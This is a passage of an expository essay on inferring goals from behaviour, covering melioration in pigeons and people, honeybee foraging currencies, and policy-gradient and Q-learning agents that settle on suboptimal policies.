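where v₁′ and v₂′ are the rates at which the local rates change as x changes. The term in square brackets is the internality. A maximiser stops where the whole expression is zero, while a meliorator stops where v₁ = v₂, whatever the bracket is worth. The two stopping points coincide only if the bracket also happens to be zero. Herrnstein and colleagues attach a weight μ to the corresponding term in their own equations, so that μ = 0 gives melioration, μ = 1 gives maximisation, and values in between describe agents who take some account of the internality.

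A meliorating bird is therefore not stuck with respect to total reward, because it was never improving on total reward. In this respect it is more like the ant colony on the long branch than the maze learner at left-left.

The fact that the bird can be described as maximising something is no evidence that it has an objective. With two options there is always some quantity whose slope is v₁ − v₂, and anyone can construct it after seeing the rule. In the example it is ln x − 2x, which peaks at one half.

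### Pigeons that gave up food

Herrnstein and Heyman (1979), in *Is matching compatible with reinforcement maximization on concurrent variable interval variable ratio?*, gave four pigeons an interval key and a ratio key. The birds came close to matching, but their time was biased towards the interval key and their pecks towards the ratio key. Herrnstein and Heyman calculated that the birds lost about 60 rewards an hour by matching.

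That result shows a shortfall but doesn't explain it. The birds might have been trying to increase their total payoff and failed to find the best division of their time. Vaughan (1981), in *Melioration, matching, and maximization*, ran a more revealing test with three pigeons. The payoff on each of two keys depended on how the bird had recently divided its time between them, and Vaughan changed this rule partway through the experiment.

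| | Melioration predicts, for time on the right key | Maximisation predicts | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First condition | 12.5–25% | 12.5–25% | 12.5–25% |
| Second condition | 75–87.5% | 12.5–25% | 75–87.5% |

All three birds moved to the right key in the second condition and lost a substantial amount of food by doing so. A third hypothesis, that animals minimise their deviation from matching, also failed, because it predicted the birds would stay where they were.

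A local optimum can't explain this move, because the birds began the second condition at the better division of time. An agent that took only steps that increased its total reward might have failed to find that division, but it would not have left it. Vaughan's birds shifted their time toward the option with the higher local rate of reward, even as their total reward fell.

The earlier experiment used only three birds and one change of condition, which is little evidence for a general theory. In *Melioration revisited*, Bland, Cowie and colleagues (2018) repeated it with several reversals and also recorded how choice changed within a session. Most of their pigeons followed the local rates each time the rates changed, even when this lowered their total payoff. The within-session data suggested that pigeons do this only if they can tell the local rates apart.

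Alsop (2018) commented on the replication, and Bland and colleagues replied in *Dependent scheduling and evidence for melioration* (2019). Under dependent scheduling, a bird must collect the reward assigned to one key before the apparatus sets up another reward, which limits how much the bird's choices can change the proportion of rewards it gets from each key. Experimenters who use this method must show that the birds are following local reward rates and that the schedule is not forcing the result.

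### What the birds might be maximising

An observer who assumes that the bird in the invented example is doing the best it can will look for a benefit she has left out. A little more time on the interval key loses the bird food at a rate of two rewards a minute, so she will conclude that it gets something else there that is worth as much. The same inference misled Ada, but it could be correct here, because rewards on the interval key become available as time passes and the bird can rest while it waits.

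Green, Rachlin and Hanson (1983) objected in *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio-Interval Schedules* that, in the standard experiments, the value of leisure partly offsets the value of food. They replaced the interval key with a second ratio key. Pecks on one of the keys advanced the counters for both, which reproduced the internality without rewarding idleness. The pigeons spent more time on the interval-like key than would maximise food, but less than melioration predicted. Herrnstein and colleagues regard this result as atypical and say its cause is disputed.

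Heyman and Herrnstein (1986), in *More on concurrent interval-ratio schedules*, equalised the effort required by the two options, and the birds still matched. If leisure had been responsible for the earlier results, removing the difference in effort should have moved the birds towards the ratio key. Vaughan's experiment also counts against a fixed preference for one key, because his birds favoured the left key under one arrangement and the right key under the other. Bland and colleagues' repeated reversals are stronger evidence against such a preference.

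Staddon (1992), in *Rationality, melioration and law-of-effect models for choice*, defended the wider idea that animals maximise some quantity other than total food. He thought Herrnstein had underrated economic models and overrated melioration, which he considered poorly defined. But he also acknowledged that his own side's theory, rational choice, is too flexible, because a theorist who can decide what the animal maximises after seeing the data can fit almost any steady division of time.

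Prelec (1982) proposed a test that would avoid this problem because it applies to any currency. An agent can maximise the total of whatever it values only if it responds to marginal returns, meaning what one more minute on a key would add. On an interval key, the average return can be high while the marginal return is almost nothing, as in the table above. Prelec argued that animals are insensitive to marginal variables, which undermines Rachlin's and Staddon's theories of value as well as the simple hypothesis that animals maximise food. In a reply, Prelec (1983) added that the difficulty does not depend on assuming that value is proportional to the amount of food, and applies unchanged to the general case. Insensitivity to marginal returns is better evidence against a hidden currency than any single failure to maximise food.

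Silberberg and Ziriax (1985) proposed instead that Vaughan's pigeons were maximising from moment to moment, pecking whichever key was more likely to be rewarded on the next peck. They repeated his procedure, in which a bird's choices in one period determine the rewards in the next, using periods of either four minutes or six seconds. The four-minute results resembled Vaughan's, but with six-second periods the birds' choices fitted moment-to-moment maximising better than melioration. Simulated birds that followed the moment-to-moment rule reproduced both results.

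Defenders of melioration replied that only the new theory's developers could derive clear predictions from it, and that no data both supported it and contradicted melioration. The dispute is hard to settle because, as *The active time model of concurrent choice* notes, melioration does not specify the period over which an animal calculates local rates. If that period is short enough, the two rules are hard to distinguish.

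This disagreement matters less to an observer trying to infer what the bird wants than it did to the participants. Both rules explain the lost food without assuming that the bird has an unusual taste or represents the total food it gets. Herrnstein and Vaughan's version, a local rule with no overall objective, fits the downhill move and the reversals with the fewest added assumptions, though the pigeons of Green and colleagues remain an exception to it.

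### People and the faster coin

People can be told what to aim for, which makes their goals less uncertain. In an early experiment that Herrnstein and colleagues describe, 17 people had ten minutes to earn as much as possible, at two cents each time they pressed either of two keys. After a press of key 1, the wait before the next press was always two seconds shorter than after a press of key 2. But both waits grew with the proportion of key-1 presses among the last ten. Someone who always pressed key 1 earned about 67 per cent as much as someone who always pressed key 2. Nobody maximised their earnings, and all but one person pressed key 1 more often than key 2.

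One explanation is that people are impatient and want each coin quickly. Herrnstein and colleagues tested this with a computerised "money machine" on which a fast coin took 2 + 4r seconds to fall and a slow coin took 4 + 4r, where r was the recent proportion of fast coins. Each coin therefore took 6 seconds if people always chose the fast one and 4 seconds if they always chose the slow one. In one session people kept every coin that fell. In another they lost a cent for every coin, so they did best by making the coins fall as slowly as possible. In that second session, an impatient person who kept choosing the fast coin would have done well by accident, because choosing it raises r and lengthens the wait for both coins.

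When r covered the last ten choices, most people took the option with the better immediate payoff in both sessions. They picked the fast coin when earning money and the slow one when trying to avoid losing it, and both choices left them worse off. In three of the four groups, people made such choices 83 to 87 per cent of the time on average. In the fourth, whose members lost coins in their first session, the average was 61 per cent. This may reflect a small effect of impatience, but the overall difference between earning and losing fell just short of statistical significance. Because people's choices reversed with their instructions, an observer who inferred a preference for fast coins would have been wrong. People were pursuing the assigned aim by comparing immediate payoffs.

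The display of the payoff also mattered. In another experiment, the options differed in the coin value printed on the screen, and the internality had the same straight-line form. People took the better immediate option on only about 31 per cent of choices, compared with 78 per cent when the options differed in delay. People also came closer to maximising when payoffs depended on their last 6 choices rather than their last 20. An on-screen arrow showing the current mix of choices made little difference in these experiments, though later researchers found that clearer cues to the state of a task can help people to maximise.

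In a final experiment, Herrnstein and colleagues varied the hints given to three groups of 12 people doing the delay task. By the end, people with no hint took the fast option on 86 per cent of choices. Those told that repeated choices might change the speed of both options took it on 73 per cent. The third group was told which option sped up both payoffs and which slowed them down, and took the fast option on 40 per cent of choices. Only about three of those 12 came close to maximising. When asked why they had ignored the hint, some said they had not fully believed it, or that their own results had made them doubt it.

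### The Harvard game

A version with random payoffs, known as the Harvard game, became a standard test of melioration in people. Sims, Neth and colleagues, in *Melioration as Rational Choice* (2013), ran it with 12 students. On each of 800 trials a student pressed one of two buttons and received either 2 cents or nothing. If n is the number of times she had pressed the maximising button in her last ten choices, the chances of a reward were

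maximising button: (2/3) × (n/10)
meliorating button: 1/3 + (2/3) × (n/10)

On the current trial, the meliorating button always earns a third of a reward more, on average, than the maximising button. But each press of the maximising button adds one fifteenth to the chance of a reward on each of the next ten trials, whichever button the student presses then, for an average gain of two thirds of a reward. A student who presses only the maximising button can expect to earn $10.67 over the session, compared with $5.33 for pressing only the meliorating button.

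If someone presses the maximising button on a random share m of trials, the long-run chance of a reward per trial is 1/3 + m/3. This chance rises linearly with m, so the only optimum is at m = 1. Someone who always meliorates has the lowest chance of a reward, and even a small increase in m would raise it. The improvement is hard to notice because the loss is immediate, while the gain is spread over the next ten trials as slightly better odds.

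The students chose the maximising button on 46.4 per cent of trials and earned $7.72 on average. Seven of the 12 significantly favoured melioration, three favoured maximisation, and the group showed no significant change over the session. Earlier researchers had interpreted such results as irrationality or impulsiveness. Herrnstein and Prelec (1991) had argued in *Melioration* that choices spread over time can be predictably worse by the person's own preferences.

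### Would a rational learner meliorate?

Sims and colleagues asked what a person who wanted the most money should have believed, given what she had seen. The experimenter knows the payoff rule, but the student has to discover three things. She does not know how many past choices matter, which sequences of choices are equivalent, or what each button pays in each state. The "rational learner" is a Bayesian model that begins with a prior over all three and updates it after every trial:

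P(w, f, θ | record) ∝ P(record | w, f, θ) × P(θ | w, f) × P(f | w) × P(w)

Here w is the number of past choices that matter, and each value from 0 to 10 is equally likely at the start. The function f groups sequences of choices into states, and θ is the set of reward probabilities in those states. The prior over f favours grouping a new sequence with one already seen, but it allows any grouping.

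Sims and colleagues fed each student's record into the model. After 400 trials, the model wrongly ranked constant maximisation as the worst strategy and constant melioration as the best for about half the students. Students whose records gave more support to maximisation went on to maximise more, with correlations mostly between 0.5 and 0.9.

Someone who presses the two buttons at random, half the time each, gets a reward on two thirds of her meliorating presses and one third of her maximising presses. If she pressed only the meliorating button, she would get a reward on one third of her presses, and if she pressed only the maximising button, on two thirds. Unless she works out that her past choices affect the odds, she would naturally but wrongly conclude from her record that the meliorating button is better.

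Sims and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in their analysis. Students' choices largely determined what they saw, so their beliefs could be reasonable given poor evidence they had produced themselves. The main analysis sets aside whether people explored well, but the researchers then examine this with simulations. When the model made its own choices, it too settled on melioration. With random, evenly divided choices, it needed more than 20,000 trials before it favoured maximisation, which would take a person nearly 24 hours. Pressing the maximising button on a random three quarters of trials did not help, because the rare meliorating presses were then rewarded so often.

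A simulated learner did accurately estimate the payoffs, in roughly the number of trials the students had, when it repeated its previous choice three times in four. Sims and colleagues reply that nothing in the task indicated to the students that they should explore this way.

That reply is weaker than it looks, because a student could compare the buttons by pressing one 50 times in a row and then the other 50 times. If she ignored the first ten trials of each run, while the odds were still adjusting, she could expect about 27 rewards in 40 from the maximising button and 13 in 40 from the other. That difference is about three times what chance would typically produce, and the test uses one eighth of the session. Students were told that their winnings depended on their choices and could range from about $5 to $11, which gave them some reason to try it. The model starts with a ten in eleven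 probability that past choices matter, so an agent that planned its experiments well would also have reason to try long runs. But the simulated learner did not plan its experiments. Optimal exploration was too hard to compute, so Sims and colleagues had it choose among strategies with a noisy rule based on each strategy's estimated value.

They have therefore shown that a learner with a sensible prior and an ordinary way of exploring would meliorate while trying to maximise its total, though not that the best possible learner would. This is still enough to show that we can't infer impatience from melioration. It also suggests another explanation for why impulsive people meliorate more in this game. Their choices may be more variable, so they would see fewer long runs and get more misleading evidence, even if they care about the future as much as anyone.

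The explanation fits other cases less well. The money machine had no random payoffs, so its users could measure each delay directly. Those given the strongest hint also knew which option slowed the machine down. They still had to judge whether that effect outweighed a two-second difference on every choice, and some distrusted the hint. But their learning problem was much easier than the students', and most of them still failed to maximise. The explanation fits Vaughan's pigeons even less well, because they had already been earning more with the division of time they abandoned.

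Someone may meliorate because she has seen too little evidence or because she cannot resist the immediate payoff, and her choices can be identical in either case. Methods that infer a goal and a way of planning together have to allow for both explanations. The same ambiguity can arise with a language model that chooses greedily. An experimenter could help distinguish the explanations in the Harvard game by having everyone complete a long run on each button and then choose freely. A player who had lacked evidence should then switch buttons. Lack of evidence would not explain why a player went back to the meliorating button after seeing both totals.

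## Honeybees that fly home with part loads

A honeybee carries nectar home in her crop, an expandable pouch in front of the stomach. She often leaves with the crop only partly full, even when the flowers are yielding as much nectar as before. Many biologists had expected bees to bring home energy as fast as they could, which usually means filling up first. When the bees didn't, some researchers concluded that they maximise something else. Psychologists had also proposed rival objectives for pigeons, but the honeybee researchers used theirs to predict the size of each load.

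### Two currencies

A foraging model specifies the choices open to an animal, the limits on what it can do, and a currency. The currency stands in for fitness, because the modeller assumes that an animal that gets the most of it will also leave the most descendants. Two currencies dominate the work on bees:

net rate = (gain − cost) / time

efficiency = gain / cost

Gain is the energy in the nectar, and cost is the energy the bee burns on the trip. The bee does not need to calculate either. Higginson and Gilbert (2004) point out that researchers can use a currency to predict an animal's behaviour as long as the animal acts roughly as if it were maximising that currency.

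A bee with a fixed number of hours in which to forage delivers most by maximising net rate, but one that can burn only a fixed amount of energy before she wears out delivers most by maximising efficiency.

### Why a part load can be efficient

Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston (1985), in *Honeybees maximize efficiency by not filling their crop*, assumed that a flying bee burns about 1 per cent more energy for each extra milligram she carries. Their average figures, for flights of 20 seconds between flowers, are enough for a short calculation. Each flower yields 10.05 joules. The cost in joules of a trip to n flowers is roughly

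C(n) = 1.84 + 0.725n + 0.005n²

The first term is the energy the bee uses however many flowers it visits, mainly on the journey out and back and during its time in the hive. The second is mostly the energy used to fly from flower to flower. The third is the energy used to carry the load, which grows with the square of n because the bee carries the nectar from each flower on every later flight.

Efficiency is highest when the cost per flower is lowest:

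C(n)/n = 1.84/n + 0.725 + 0.005n

As n increases, the first term shrinks and the last one grows. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at n = √(1.84/0.005), or about 19 flowers. A full crop holds the nectar of about 55 flowers.

| Flowers visited | Length of round trip | Cost per flower | Gain per joule spent | Net rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 min | 0.96 J | 10.5 | 157 mW |
| 19 | 14 min | 0.92 J | 11.0 | 200 mW |
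| 30 | 20 min | 0.94 J | 10.7 | 224 mW |
| 55 (full crop) | 34 min | 1.03 J | 9.7 | 245 mW |

A bee's net rate of energy gain keeps rising until her crop is full, because each round trip includes nearly four minutes in the hive and a bee that carries more spends less of her day there. In ten hours of foraging, she would bring home a net 8,800 joules in full loads but only 7,200 in loads of 19 flowers. If she could burn only 1,000 joules in her life, however, she would bring home more in the smaller loads, a net 10,000 joules compared with 8,700 in full loads.

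### Twelve bees and a sliding cover

Schmid-Hempel and colleagues trained honeybees to visit three artificial flowers 30 metres from the hive. Each flower held one microlitre of sugar solution, and the experimenters refilled it after every visit. They used a sliding cover to control how long a bee had to fly before she could land on the next flower. Each of the 12 bees had a different average flight time, from about 4 to 50 seconds. Each bee made eight trips, and the experimenters analysed the last four.

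Under the efficiency model, loads should be much smaller when flights between flowers are longer, because the bee carries her nectar for longer. With the average figures, the most efficient load falls from about 49 flowers when flights last 4 seconds to about 8 when they last 50. The load that maximises net rate stays at or near a full crop over almost the whole range, and is still about 47 flowers at 50 seconds.

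The bees' loads fell as the flights grew longer, and most were well short of a full crop. When Schmid-Hempel and colleagues predicted each bee's load from her own flight and handling times, the observed loads differed significantly from the rate model's predictions but not from the efficiency model's. Doubling or halving the assumed metabolic rates did not change which model fitted better. Leaving out the time in the hive improved the rate model's fit, but the efficiency model still fitted significantly better.

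A line fitted to the 12 observations against the efficiency model's predictions has a slope of 0.66, where perfect agreement would give 1. The bees therefore adjusted their loads less than the model predicted, and its predictions were least accurate for long flights.

To explain why efficiency might matter to a honeybee, Schmid-Hempel and colleagues cited evidence that a worker's flight metabolism deteriorates the more she flies. If the hive can raise only a limited number of workers in a season, it may collect more when each one uses her energy sparingly.

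### Longer journeys

In the follow-up, *Central-place foraging in honey bees*, Kacelnik, Houston and Schmid-Hempel (1986) acknowledged that they had thought of this rationale after seeing the result. They reasoned that the argument would be stronger if the same model worked elsewhere, and turned to measurements Josué Núñez had published in 1982. His bees flew between 100 and 2,000 metres to feeders with different flow rates. The bees filled their crops more fully when the flow was faster and the journey longer.

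Both currencies predict those trends, so the test depended on the actual sizes of the loads. The predicted sizes were sensitive to how much a load raises a bee's energy use at the feeder, which nobody had measured well. Kacelnik and colleagues tried a wide range of values to find which made each currency fit. Net rate fitted only if a load raised energy use by more than it would for a bee that flew the whole time she was at the feeder. They estimated that Núñez's bees flew for about 30 per cent of their time there. Efficiency fitted with physiologically plausible values.

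Efficiency also predicted that, at intermediate flows, crops would be full for journeys of slightly over 1,000 metres, which fitted Núñez's finding that loads increased up to 1,000 metres and then levelled off. At high flows, it predicted full crops whatever the distance, but on journeys of 600 metres or less, the bees' loads stopped increasing before their crops were full.

This was a weaker test than a prediction made before the experiment. Núñez's results were already in print when the first model appeared, and an important quantity, the energy a bee uses to carry nectar, was free to vary within limits. Those limits allowed the researchers to reject net rate. Without them, a bee that maximised net rate and used a great deal of energy to carry nectar could have collected the same loads as one that maximised efficiency. Kacelnik and colleagues themselves cautioned that failing to reject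 a model does not prove it right.

### The cost of carrying

Moffatt (2000), in *Changes in the metabolic rate of the foraging honeybee*, measured more directly how much energy bees use to carry a load, by recording the carbon dioxide produced by free-flying bees at an automatic feeder. Each doubling of the sugar flow raised their metabolic rate by about 18 per cent and their final load by about 25 per cent. Heavier loads alone did not explain the higher metabolic rate, because it also rose with the flow among bees carrying the same weight in their crops. At low flows, their metabolic rate stayed constant as their crops filled. Moffatt concluded that the weight carried does not determine how much energy foraging takes, and that this weakens support for the efficiency hypothesis.

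*Flight metabolism and kinematics of pollen and nectar load* reports a similar result for hovering honeybees. They used more energy when loaded than when unloaded, but the size of the load, up to 71 milligrams, made no difference.

These findings cast doubt on the term 0.005n² in the calculation. Without it, every additional flower lowers the energy spent per flower, and the most efficient load is a full crop. Adding a fixed amount of energy for each second of loaded flight would not change this, because the amount would not grow with the load. Net rate also favours a full crop if carrying takes no extra energy. If carrying takes as little energy as the findings suggest, neither currency explains the part loads. However, Moffatt found that metabolic rate rose during visits when the flow was fast, so carrying may still take some extra energy in those conditions.

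Stabentheiner and Kovac (2016), in *Honeybee economics*, measured energy use and intake together in 22 bees and could not confirm that bees gain efficiency by leaving early. Efficiency at the feeder did not depend on how much a bee drank when the flow was limited, and rose with the amount when it was unlimited. The bees drank from a single artificial flower, so they never carried a growing load between flowers, which accounts for most of the energy spent on carrying in the 1985 model. Stabentheiner and Kovac argue that honeybees have no single fixed currency. With unlimited sugar, their bees spent extra energy on warming themselves, which let them drink faster. With a slow flow, which warmth could not speed up, they saved energy instead.

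Afik and Shafir (2007), in *Effect of Ambient Temperature on Crop Loading*, also found that bees went home before their crops were full when they had to fly between flowers. Buckfast bees carried heavier loads than Italian bees at every temperature, so a prediction based on an average honeybee may not fit either strain.

### News at the hive

Núñez had offered another explanation, which Moffatt also favoured. Bees exchange information in the hive, so a forager who stays out until her crop is full misses news of better flowers and delays any news of her own. Returning early might reduce the nectar she brings home per hour but increase the colony's total, because workers would move sooner to the best source. The objective could still be a rate of food delivery, measured over a longer period or for the whole colony.

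In *Paying for information*, Dornhaus, Collins and colleagues modelled a forager who returns early in case she learns of a better source. Returning early can be worthwhile in principle, but in their calculations for honeybees the benefit was minimal. A forager who returns to give information fitted the data better than one who returns to receive it, so a bee might come home early to recruit others. Information and efficiency could also both contribute to the part loads, so a good fit to one would not rule out the other.

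### Bumblebees and the other currency

Biologists had generally assumed that bumblebees maximise net rate. Charlton and Houston (2010), in *What Currency Do Bumble Bees Maximize?*, reanalysed four studies that a standard textbook had cited as evidence and found that efficiency explained the results equally well. In one study, bumblebees worked their way up foxglove stems, where the higher flowers hold less nectar. Net rate predicted that they would leave after the fourth flower position and efficiency after the fifth, and the observed average was 4.55. In another, both hypotheses predicted that bees would leave a plant if its first flower held less than a critical amount of nectar, 0.25 microlitres under net rate and 0.19 under efficiency. The experimenter had tested only 0, 0.5 and 1.5 microlitres, so the results could not distinguish between the two hypotheses.

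None of those researchers had set out to compare the currencies, and they showed that the bees behaved as net rate predicted without checking whether a rival currency predicted the same behaviour. Charlton and Houston recommend changing the energy content of the food, which generally alters the predictions of net rate but not those of efficiency. In the honeybee calculation, the efficient load of 19 flowers depends only on the energy the bee uses, so a weaker nectar of the same weight would leave it unchanged.

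Pattrick, Symington and colleagues (2023) did test the currencies against each other, in *Bumblebees negotiate a trade-off between nectar quality and floral biomechanics*. They offered 36 bumblebees a choice between horizontal and vertical artificial flowers with slippery surfaces. The bees could land on the horizontal flowers but nearly always had to hover at the vertical ones, which takes little extra time but a lot of energy. Each bee first practised on flowers she could grip.

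| Sugar in vertical flowers | Sugar in horizontal flowers | Choices of vertical flowers after practice | Choices of vertical flowers at the end of the slippery test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 35% | 93.6% | 11.9% |
| 35% | 35% | 47.1% | 0.02% |

In both groups with unequal sugar, bees would have been more efficient on the horizontal flowers by the end of the test. Only the group offered 35 per cent sugar there switched to them, which also raised its net rate. For the group offered 20 per cent, switching would have made no significant difference to net rate. Pattrick and colleagues conclude that bumblebees maximise net rate, but they advise some caution because the conclusion relies heavily on the 12 bees in the 20 per cent group, two of which did switch.

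In the University of Oxford's *New study shows how bumblebees make decisions 'on the fly'*, Pattrick suggests that the two species might differ because bumblebees store very little nectar and need a quick return, while honeybees can work at a pace that prolongs their lives. This is plausible, but like the original rationale for efficiency, it came after the result.

### Can a new currency always save the model?

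Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had already criticised this way of reasoning in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). They objected that many biologists divided an organism into separate traits and proposed an adaptive story for each. If one story failed, the biologists tried another. If a trait was not optimal for one purpose, they called it a compromise with other purposes, so even poor design counted as evidence of adaptation. Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to take seriously the possibility that some traits are not adaptations at all. Pierce and Ollason (1987) later attacked optimal foraging theory as a whole.

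The objection seems at first to apply to the honeybee work. Bees failed to maximise net rate, and researchers then proposed a currency that the bees did seem to maximise. As with the bottle cap, a modeller free to choose any currency can always find one that fits. Maynard Smith had defended optimisation models in a review the year before, but he considered the difficulty of testing them the most damaging of Lewontin's criticisms.

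Defenders of the approach reply that a new currency should be accepted only if it predicts what happens in new conditions. Nonacs and Dill argue that optimal foraging theory generates several competing hypotheses that experiments can test. The efficiency hypothesis could have failed such a test, because it had to predict how loads would change with flight time and then fit longer journeys using only plausible values for the bees' energy use. A currency chosen merely to match one average load would not have had to meet these constraints.

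The reply only partly succeeds here. Efficiency did better than net rate in both honeybee tests, but later measurements cast doubt on the extra energy that bees were assumed to use in carrying a load, on which the efficiency model's success depended. Both tests also compared one optimality model with another. Orzack and Sober, in *Optimality models & the test of adaptationism*, note that users of these models deny assuming that a trait is optimal but admit assuming that it has an adaptive explanation. A bee could match the efficiency model better than the rate model without maximising either efficiency or net rate.

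### What a stuck bee would have done

The honeybees may have been improving their net rate and got stuck, though the 1985 figures make a local optimum an unlikely reason. From 19 flowers upwards, each additional flower raises net rate until the crop is full, so a bee that varied her load slightly and kept any improvement would end up filling it. She might not notice the improvement, however, because the twentieth flower raises net rate by only 1.5 per cent and each bee made only eight trips in the experiment.

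Loads that depended on the bees' earlier flight times would have been evidence that the bees were stuck. Suppose one group began with 4-second flights and settled on large loads, a second began with 50-second flights and settled on small ones, and both then had 20-second flights. Bees that maximised efficiency should converge on about 19 flowers. If each group instead stayed close to its original loads over many trips, the bees' histories would explain the loads better than a currency would. The 1985 experiment could not test this because each bee had only one average flight time.

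Bees might also have evolved a rule of thumb that yields a high net rate at ordinary flowers, which run dry, but makes them fly home too early from flowers that an experimenter keeps refilling. Bees with this rule could converge on the same load whatever their history. Researchers would have to compare the rule's net rate with that of other rules at flowers that empty naturally to detect it.

The bumblebees that stayed on the vertical flowers raise a similar doubt, because they may have stayed from habit. They had learned to prefer those flowers when the surfaces were easy to grip, and net rate explains only why they had little reason to leave. The bees offered 35 per cent sugar overcame a similar habit, but they had more to gain by switching. If other bees were used to visiting the horizontal flowers before the slippery test, and stayed there for 20 per cent sugar, the choice that Pattrick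 and colleagues took as evidence against efficiency would depend on which flowers the bees were used to.

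## Simulated robots and game agents that settle for a poor solution

Engineers write the reward used to train a simulated robot, whereas biologists have to infer what a bee's behaviour maximises. When the robot behaves oddly, engineers can therefore ask whether another policy would have earned more reward. Sometimes one would have, and the robot failed to find it because it stopped trying alternatives too early in training.

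### How a learner stops exploring

A policy-gradient method changes an agent's policy in whichever direction increases its expected reward. The policy depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, which set the probability of each action in each situation. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts for a while, drawing each action at random with the current probabilities.
2. The algorithm adds up the reward that followed each action.
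3. It adjusts the parameters so that actions followed by more reward become more probable.
4. The agent acts again with the new probabilities.

An agent produces its own training data through the actions it takes. When an action earns reward early in training, the agent takes it more often and tries the others less, so it has fewer chances to discover that one of the others earns more.

The mathematics shows the same effect. A softmax policy gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its parameter. If the agent has a separate softmax choice in every situation, the slope of expected reward for the parameter of action a in situation s is, as Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, write it,

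slope ∝ d(s) × π(a | s) × A(s, a)

Here d(s) is roughly the share of its time that the agent spends in situation s, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a there. A(s, a) is the action's advantage, the extra reward the agent could expect from taking a once and then returning to its usual policy. Even an action with a large advantage has a slope close to zero if the agent seldom takes it or seldom reaches the situation where it would help.

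Suppose, for example, that the learner in the two-junction maze from the first section can now make a separate choice at the second junction after turning right at the first, and that it turns right again with probability q. The slope of the expected payoff with respect to q is 10p, where p is the probability of a right turn at the first junction. As the learner settles on turning left at the first junction, p and therefore the slope shrink towards zero, and the learner almost stops learning what to do after a right turn.

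### What the theory guarantees

Agarwal and colleagues proved that this kind of learning can still reach the global optimum. Their theorem requires exact slopes, a separate softmax choice in every state, sufficiently small steps, and some chance of training starting from each state.

In the maze, the last condition means that some trips begin just after a right turn at the first junction. On those trips a second right turn earns 10 and a left turn earns nothing, so the learner learns to turn right at the second junction even if it usually turns left at the first. Once it turns right there more than 40 per cent of the time, a right turn at the first junction earns more on average than the 4 it gets for left-left, so left-left is no longer a local optimum.

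The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, and Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that the time could grow exponentially with the number of states. They proved a faster rate for a version that penalises the agent heavily for letting any action's probability approach zero. They left open whether the plain method always succeeds when training never starts from some states. They illustrated the danger with a chain of H steps that has a reward only at the far end. If the agent always starts at the near end and takes the right action less than a quarter of the time at each step, the slope is at most (1/3) to the power H/4. Like the ten-junction maze, the chain produces a flat region, not a local optimum.

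In practice, an algorithm estimates the slope from the actions the agent samples. Mei, Dai and colleagues studied the effect of this sampling in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021), using a single situation with fixed, positive rewards. Plain softmax policy gradient still converges on the best action. Natural policy gradient, a faster method on which several popular algorithms are based, has a nonzero chance of settling permanently on any of the actions, including the worst.

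In an invented example, one action gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0.5, and the learner is equally likely to choose either at first. After each choice, natural policy gradient (with a step size of 1) divides the reward by the chosen action's probability and adds the result to that action's parameter. If the learner chooses the worse action first, that action's probability rises to 73 per cent. Choosing it again raises it to 84 per cent, and after ten times in a row the better action has a probability of 0.3 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities of choosing the worse action every time gives a 24 per cent chance that the learner never tries the better one.

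With the plain method and the same step size, the better action would have a probability of 9 per cent after ten draws of the worse one. That probability would then fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of draws, slowly enough that the learner is certain to try the better action eventually.

Mei and colleagues measure this difference by an algorithm's committal rate, or how quickly an action's probability approaches 1 if the agent draws nothing else. They prove that an algorithm cannot be certain of reaching the best policy if, while it draws only a worse action, its probability of drawing any other shrinks faster than one over the number of draws. They also prove that a broad class of algorithms with no outside information about which actions are better faces a trade-off between certainty and speed. They use these results to explain why the same algorithm often gives very different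 results with different random seeds, the numbers that fix its random draws. Two robots with the same code and the same reward can therefore behave differently because of a few early draws. Running several copies and keeping the best reduces the risk of ending up with a poor policy.

Another remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the agent's current average reward, from each reward before the adjustment. In the example, the average reward at even odds is 0.75, so drawing the worse action, which has a reward of 0.5, makes it less probable instead of more. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that such a baseline lets natural policy gradient reach the global optimum from sampled actions. Both results assume that the agent observes rewards without noise.

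### Policies that cannot treat each situation separately

Most practical agents use a neural network in which each parameter affects the choice in many situations, so the guarantee for agents that set each choice separately does not cover them. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives a condition that helps to rule out bad local optima: any improvement to a policy in the available set produces another policy in the set. A restricted set of policies often fails this condition.

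*Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. An agent moves between a left state and a right state. At each step, it receives a penalty of 1 for staying on the left, 0 for staying on the right, and 2 for crossing. Each step's penalty is weighted 20 per cent less than the previous step's. The agent must use the same probability of choosing "right" in both states.

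With the example's starting odds, always choosing "left" has a total cost of 5.4 and always choosing "right" has a total cost of 1.2. Yet always choosing "left" is a local optimum. If an agent on the left tries "right" once, it incurs a cost of 2 to cross, then another cost when it returns to choosing "left" and crosses back. Its total cost is 6.8, compared with 5 if it had stayed. The agent benefits from the right state only if it chooses "right" several times in a row, and when "right" is very rare, such runs are too improbable to affect the slope. The agent settles on "left" whenever its starting probability of "right" is below about 0.32.

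DeWeese and Qu propose drawing a complete rule, such as "always go right", and following it for k steps before drawing again. In their example, choosing "right" four times in a row lowers the cost from the left state to about 4.5, so the slope can reflect the improvement. They prove that the method comes very close to the best fixed rule in the restricted set as k grows.

### The same behaviour with two causes

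*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a classroom exercise in which a stuck agent and an agent with a badly chosen reward behave identically. The agent moves on a five-by-five grid and learns by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward for each action on each square. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one. Reaching the goal adds 10 to the agent's reward, and each ordinary step subtracts 0.1. The grid also contains two pits that end the episode. The penalty for falling into one is normally 10, but students can change it.

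| Reward for entering a pit | Best policy for that reward | Value of the best policy | Where the trained agent went |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Go to the goal | 6.38 | A pit, in 10 runs out of 10 |
| 20 | Go to a pit | 16.86 | A pit, in 10 runs out of 10 |

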